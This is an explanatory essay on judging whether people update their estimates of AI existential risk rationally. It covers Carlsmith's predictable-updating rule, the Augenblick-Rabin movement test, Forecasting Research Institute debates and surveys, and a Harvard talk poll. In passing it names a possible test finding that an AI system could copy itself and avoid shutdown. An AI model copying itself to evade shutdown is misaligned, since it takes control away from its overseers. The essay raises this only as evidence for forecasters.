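Someone who moves her estimate toward another person's should be able to say what that person knows, or at least why his judgment deserves weight. Someone who puts the risk at 99%, and whose friends all put it above 90%, should have to explain why she hasn't moved toward the many researchers who put it below 10%.

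An interviewer can test whether the percentage scale is shaping someone's estimate of AI risk by waiting a week and asking for it again as "1 in X". Someone who first said 15% should now say about 1 in 7. Someone who said 99% can be asked for the chance that humanity comes through safely. Their first answer implies 1 in 100, so if they now say 1 in 10, they have no settled estimate. A sceptic who said 0.01% should be roughly as surprised by an AI disaster as by a coin landing heads thirteen times in a row.

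When people name evidence that would change their estimate, you can check their arithmetic. In an illustration from the Forecasting Research Institute, a person who puts the risk at 25% gives a 20% chance to some reassuring event. Her estimate would fall to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, those figures average 25%, so her answers are consistent. Someone who says that new evidence could only raise her estimate has made a mistake, because the average of her possible later estimates is higher than her current one.

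A gap between private and public figures can have an innocent explanation. Hinton's two figures answered different questions, and he gave both openly. A gap is more worrying when an activist says 95% at a rally and 40% at home, or an engineer says 0.1% at work and 10% to his wife.

Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 any time soon, but the reasons behind it usually imply predictions about the next few years. If your colleague puts the risk at 15% because she expects safety methods to keep pace with AI, she can write down what those methods should achieve by 2028. Good results would support her reasons more than her estimate, because people's accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions hardly correlated with their views on long-run risk.

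### Worry you already expect to feel

People can also test an estimate by imagining how they will feel later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, gives an example in which you are 80% sure that a coming AI model will be "scary smart". If it is, you will put the risk of disaster at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Your estimate today should then be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

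If you say 15% today because the model doesn't exist yet, you are leaving out worry that you already expect to feel.

You can still sometimes predict which way your estimate will move, even though the average change you expect has to be zero. In this example, your estimate has an 80% chance of rising by 8 points, from 42% to 50%. It also has a 20% chance of falling by 32 points, so the average change is zero.

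This rule limits how much more worried you can expect to become. If your estimate is 5%, you can't think there is more than a 50% chance that it will ever reach 10%. In general, the chance that your estimate will grow to x times its current value is at most 1 in x. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.01% therefore has to be at least 99% sure that it will never reach 1%. If he is waiting for a paper in a leading journal before taking the risk seriously, he should ask how likely such a paper is. A 10% chance of a paper that would raise his estimate to 1% justifies an estimate of 0.1% today.

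The limit also applies to very high estimates. Someone who is 99.99% sure of disaster can expect at most a 1% chance that future evidence will lower her estimate to 99%. Carlsmith recalls a worried researcher who would accept experimental results as grounds for concern, but only theoretical arguments as grounds for comfort. That researcher would have failed the test as badly as a sceptic who ignores every warning.

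Carlsmith's own 5% estimate did not pass this test. His 2021 report gave a 65% chance that AI able to plan and seek power would be feasible by 2070, which implied that once such AI existed, he would be about 92% confident that things would turn out fine. But when he imagined facing machines that surpassed people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than that level of confidence implied. He later more than doubled his estimate, a change that, by his own rule, he should have considered less than 50% likely in 2021. He allows that new evidence might justify the change, but thinks he may have been wrong, and he advises people in that position to admit it instead of defending an old number for the sake of consistency.

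A predictable rise in an estimate isn't always a mistake. Carlsmith gives an example he credits to Katja Grace. You are on a boat, and there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles down the river. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. After a mile there will be a sign if there is no waterfall. You will probably see no sign, and your estimate will go up to 10%. Someone who thinks that powerful AI is likely and the danger from it small is in a similar position, and should expect to get slightly more worried as AI improves. But if her estimate jumps to 50% as AI improves, she has either learned something surprising or was too calm before.

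The method also assumes that your future self will judge better than you do now. Carlsmith points out that a person with a phobia of flying knows she will think a crash is likely once she boards, but that this gives her no reason to raise her estimate before the flight.

### How much a rational estimate moves

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) offers a test that requires only a record of someone's estimates. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the estimate. Uncertainty at an estimate of p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, the expected total movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

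The proof is short. If an estimate goes from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (1 − 2p)(q − p).

On average, a rational person's next estimate, q, equals her current estimate, p. Carlsmith's examples rely on this rule. So q − p averages zero, and so does the whole expression. The same is true of every later step.

Someone who starts at 10% has an uncertainty of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If she eventually learns whether the disaster happens, her squared changes should therefore add up to 0.09 on average. Suppose a safety test will take her to zero if an AI system passes and to 40% if it fails. For her 10% to be consistent, she has to give failure a 25% chance:

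| What happens | Chance | Her estimates | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system passes | 75% | 10%, 0% | 0.01 |
| It fails, but there is no disaster | 15% | 10%, 40%, 0% | 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 |
| It fails, and disaster follows | 10% | 10%, 40%, 100% | 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45 |

Weighted by their chances, the three totals average 0.09.

Too little movement over many questions suggests that a person gives news too little weight or clings to her earlier view. Too much suggests that she overreacts to news or forgets earlier evidence when new evidence arrives. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014. The forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in the forecasters' uncertainty justified, and people who revised a lot on one question tended to do so on others. If people forecast AI risk this way, we should worry about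 overreaction at least as much as stubbornness.

One person's record on one question proves little, especially if the estimate changed only in small steps. Suppose a 10% risk of disaster is spread evenly over a century and the disaster would come without warning. In nine cases out of ten, a rational person's estimate would fall to zero in steps too small to notice, with almost no movement. In the tenth, it would jump to 100%, with a movement of about 0.9. The average movement is still 0.09, but someone who saw only a record without a disaster could not tell the rational person from a stubborn one.

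A forecaster's estimates have to move a great deal before the test rejects them. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational person who starts at 10% has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 1.64. A forecaster would have to switch between 10% and 20% more than 160 times to reach that total. More specific calculations can reject some patterns after fewer changes. One of Carlsmith's readers worked out that a rational person at 20% has less than a 0.5% chance of going up to 30% and back ten times.

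When someone's estimate is exactly 50%, the factor 1 − 2p is zero, so the test can't detect any mistake they make in moving away from it. The test can also miss errors that cancel out. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Someone who overreacts to every headline about AI but underreacts to an important experiment could end up with about the right total movement.

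In *Base-Rate Neglect*, Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019) model people who give too little weight to what they already believed. These people overreact to news, yet their beliefs are still too moderate on average. Suppose you are 90% sure of something and get new evidence that is twice as likely if you are right as if you are wrong. Your confidence should rise to about 95%. If you ignored your starting point entirely, it would instead fall to about 67%, closer to the middle, even though the evidence supported your view.

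### Months of argument, little movement

Participants in the 2022 tournament had four months and a financial incentive to persuade each other, but neither side moved the other much. Karger and colleagues write that this would be puzzling if the participants had been rational agents patiently weighing evidence about the future. But a rational person should change her estimate only as far as she learns something new. If both sides mostly heard arguments they already knew, those arguments gave them little reason to move. Their continued confidence is harder to defend, because they had also learned that many well-informed people disagreed with them.

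The Forecasting Research Institute took a closer look in April and May 2023, in a project that *Risk Analysis* later covered in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). It recruited 22 people. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 worried participants were all specialists, recommended by Open Philanthropy's staff and other effective altruists. For eight weeks they read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians:

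| | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Hours of work | 31 | 80 |
| AI beats people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Extinction or other severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

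The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the worried group lowered its estimates. The sceptics' arguments may not have caused much of this change. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Those three did well on the test of naming evidence, since they could point to something in the world that had changed.

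The two groups agreed that very capable AI was coming. They disagreed about how long it would take AI to far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be even for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics also assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived, and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

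Participants then looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would make the sceptics take the danger more seriously, and its absence would reassure the worried group. Yet the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 points to about 21.5. Both sides could name evidence that would change their estimates, but none that would bring them close together by 2030.

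News about AI's economic effects, or about progress in many of its abilities, would have moved both groups even less. An outsider whose estimate rises whenever a company announces a more capable model should therefore question that reaction. Such news could reasonably alarm someone who had doubted that AI would get so good, but both groups already expected it to.

Both groups also found it highly informative to ask whether their own peers would change their minds. That could reflect conformity, but the Forecasting Research Institute thinks it more likely that participants trusted their peers to move only in response to surprising news. You can't distinguish these explanations by asking only whether someone's estimate follows other people's. You also have to ask what that person thinks the others would have learned.

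People also fail to convert their opponents in fields other than AI. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 scholars who had run joint studies with academic rivals. Few had given up their original theory, though many had gained a more nuanced understanding of the problem. Even these results may overstate how well such collaborations work, because nobody who had abandoned one replied. The scholars also had an advantage over the AI forecasters, because rivals in psychology can agree on an experiment and see the result.

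### What a year of AI progress changed

People may change their views more with time than in response to argument. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) compares the answers its LEAP panel gave to the same question about nine months apart. Panelists predicted how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture.

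| Group | Mean forecast, summer 2025 | Mean forecast, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one. The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and closed roughly half the gap between the two groups. Superforecasters had underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did in the 2022 tournament, so a shift toward the experts is what you would expect if they were learning from the results.

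One rise like this could be a fair response to a surprising year. If the averages rise again in each of the next few waves, the panel will seem to keep waiting to see progress that it could have predicted. The forecasts are about AI's importance, so someone could move from level 8 to level 9 because she expects AI to cure most diseases.

The same survey included predictions that are easier to score. Experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming that happens, their median date was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. Panelists also forecast the length of the longest software tasks AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model could complete tasks of an hour and a half. The median forecast for the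 end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Forecasters who had expected that to take until December had good reason to revise their other dates.

People with more dramatic expectations can keep the same kind of record. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives new, slightly earlier dates for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The forecasters plan to keep publishing updates, so in a few years anyone will be able to check whether they changed their dates in line with the evidence or always kept them the same number of years away.

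### An evening at Harvard

A public event at Harvard in March 2026 shows how hard it is to tell evidence from persuasion. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes. One of his objections was that language models learn from human writing and so may be better able to understand human values. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

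Among the 89 people in the matched sample, the median rose from the 40–60% band, which the survey labelled "roughly a coin flip", to the 60–80% band. How far they moved depended on how much they already knew:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
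| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

We would expect this pattern if people were responding to evidence, since newcomers had the most to learn, but also if newcomers were the easiest to sway. We can learn almost nothing from the experts' fall, because only two of the ten changed their answers.

The response bands make the change look larger than it was. The median rose by one band, from a midpoint of 50% to one of 70%, but the average estimate rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same band both times. With bands this wide, a rise from 59% to 61% would count as 20 points and a rise from 41% to 59% as zero.

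Only about half of the roughly 180 attendees are in the matched sample, so self-selection affected who answered as well as who came. Those who stayed to answer twice may have liked the talk more than those who didn't. The poll was anonymous, which reduces social pressure, but people had just spent an hour listening to a speaker who plainly hoped for a high answer. Their confidence in their estimates also rose, especially among newcomers. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs, but a good speaker can also make an audience more confident without giving it good evidence.

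Soares had a stake in the outcome because he co-wrote the book, gave the talk, runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the study. That is a reason to want someone else to repeat the work. It doesn't make the figures wrong, and the paper discusses self-selection, social pressure and the small number of experts.

Under Carlsmith's rule, if the newcomers could have known in advance that the evening would raise the estimates of people like them by 12 points on average, they should have either raised their own estimates beforehand or discounted the talk because they expected to hear mainly one side. A second event with an equally skilled sceptic as the main speaker would help to show which they should have done. If newcomers there lowered their estimates by 12 points, both audiences were probably following the speaker.
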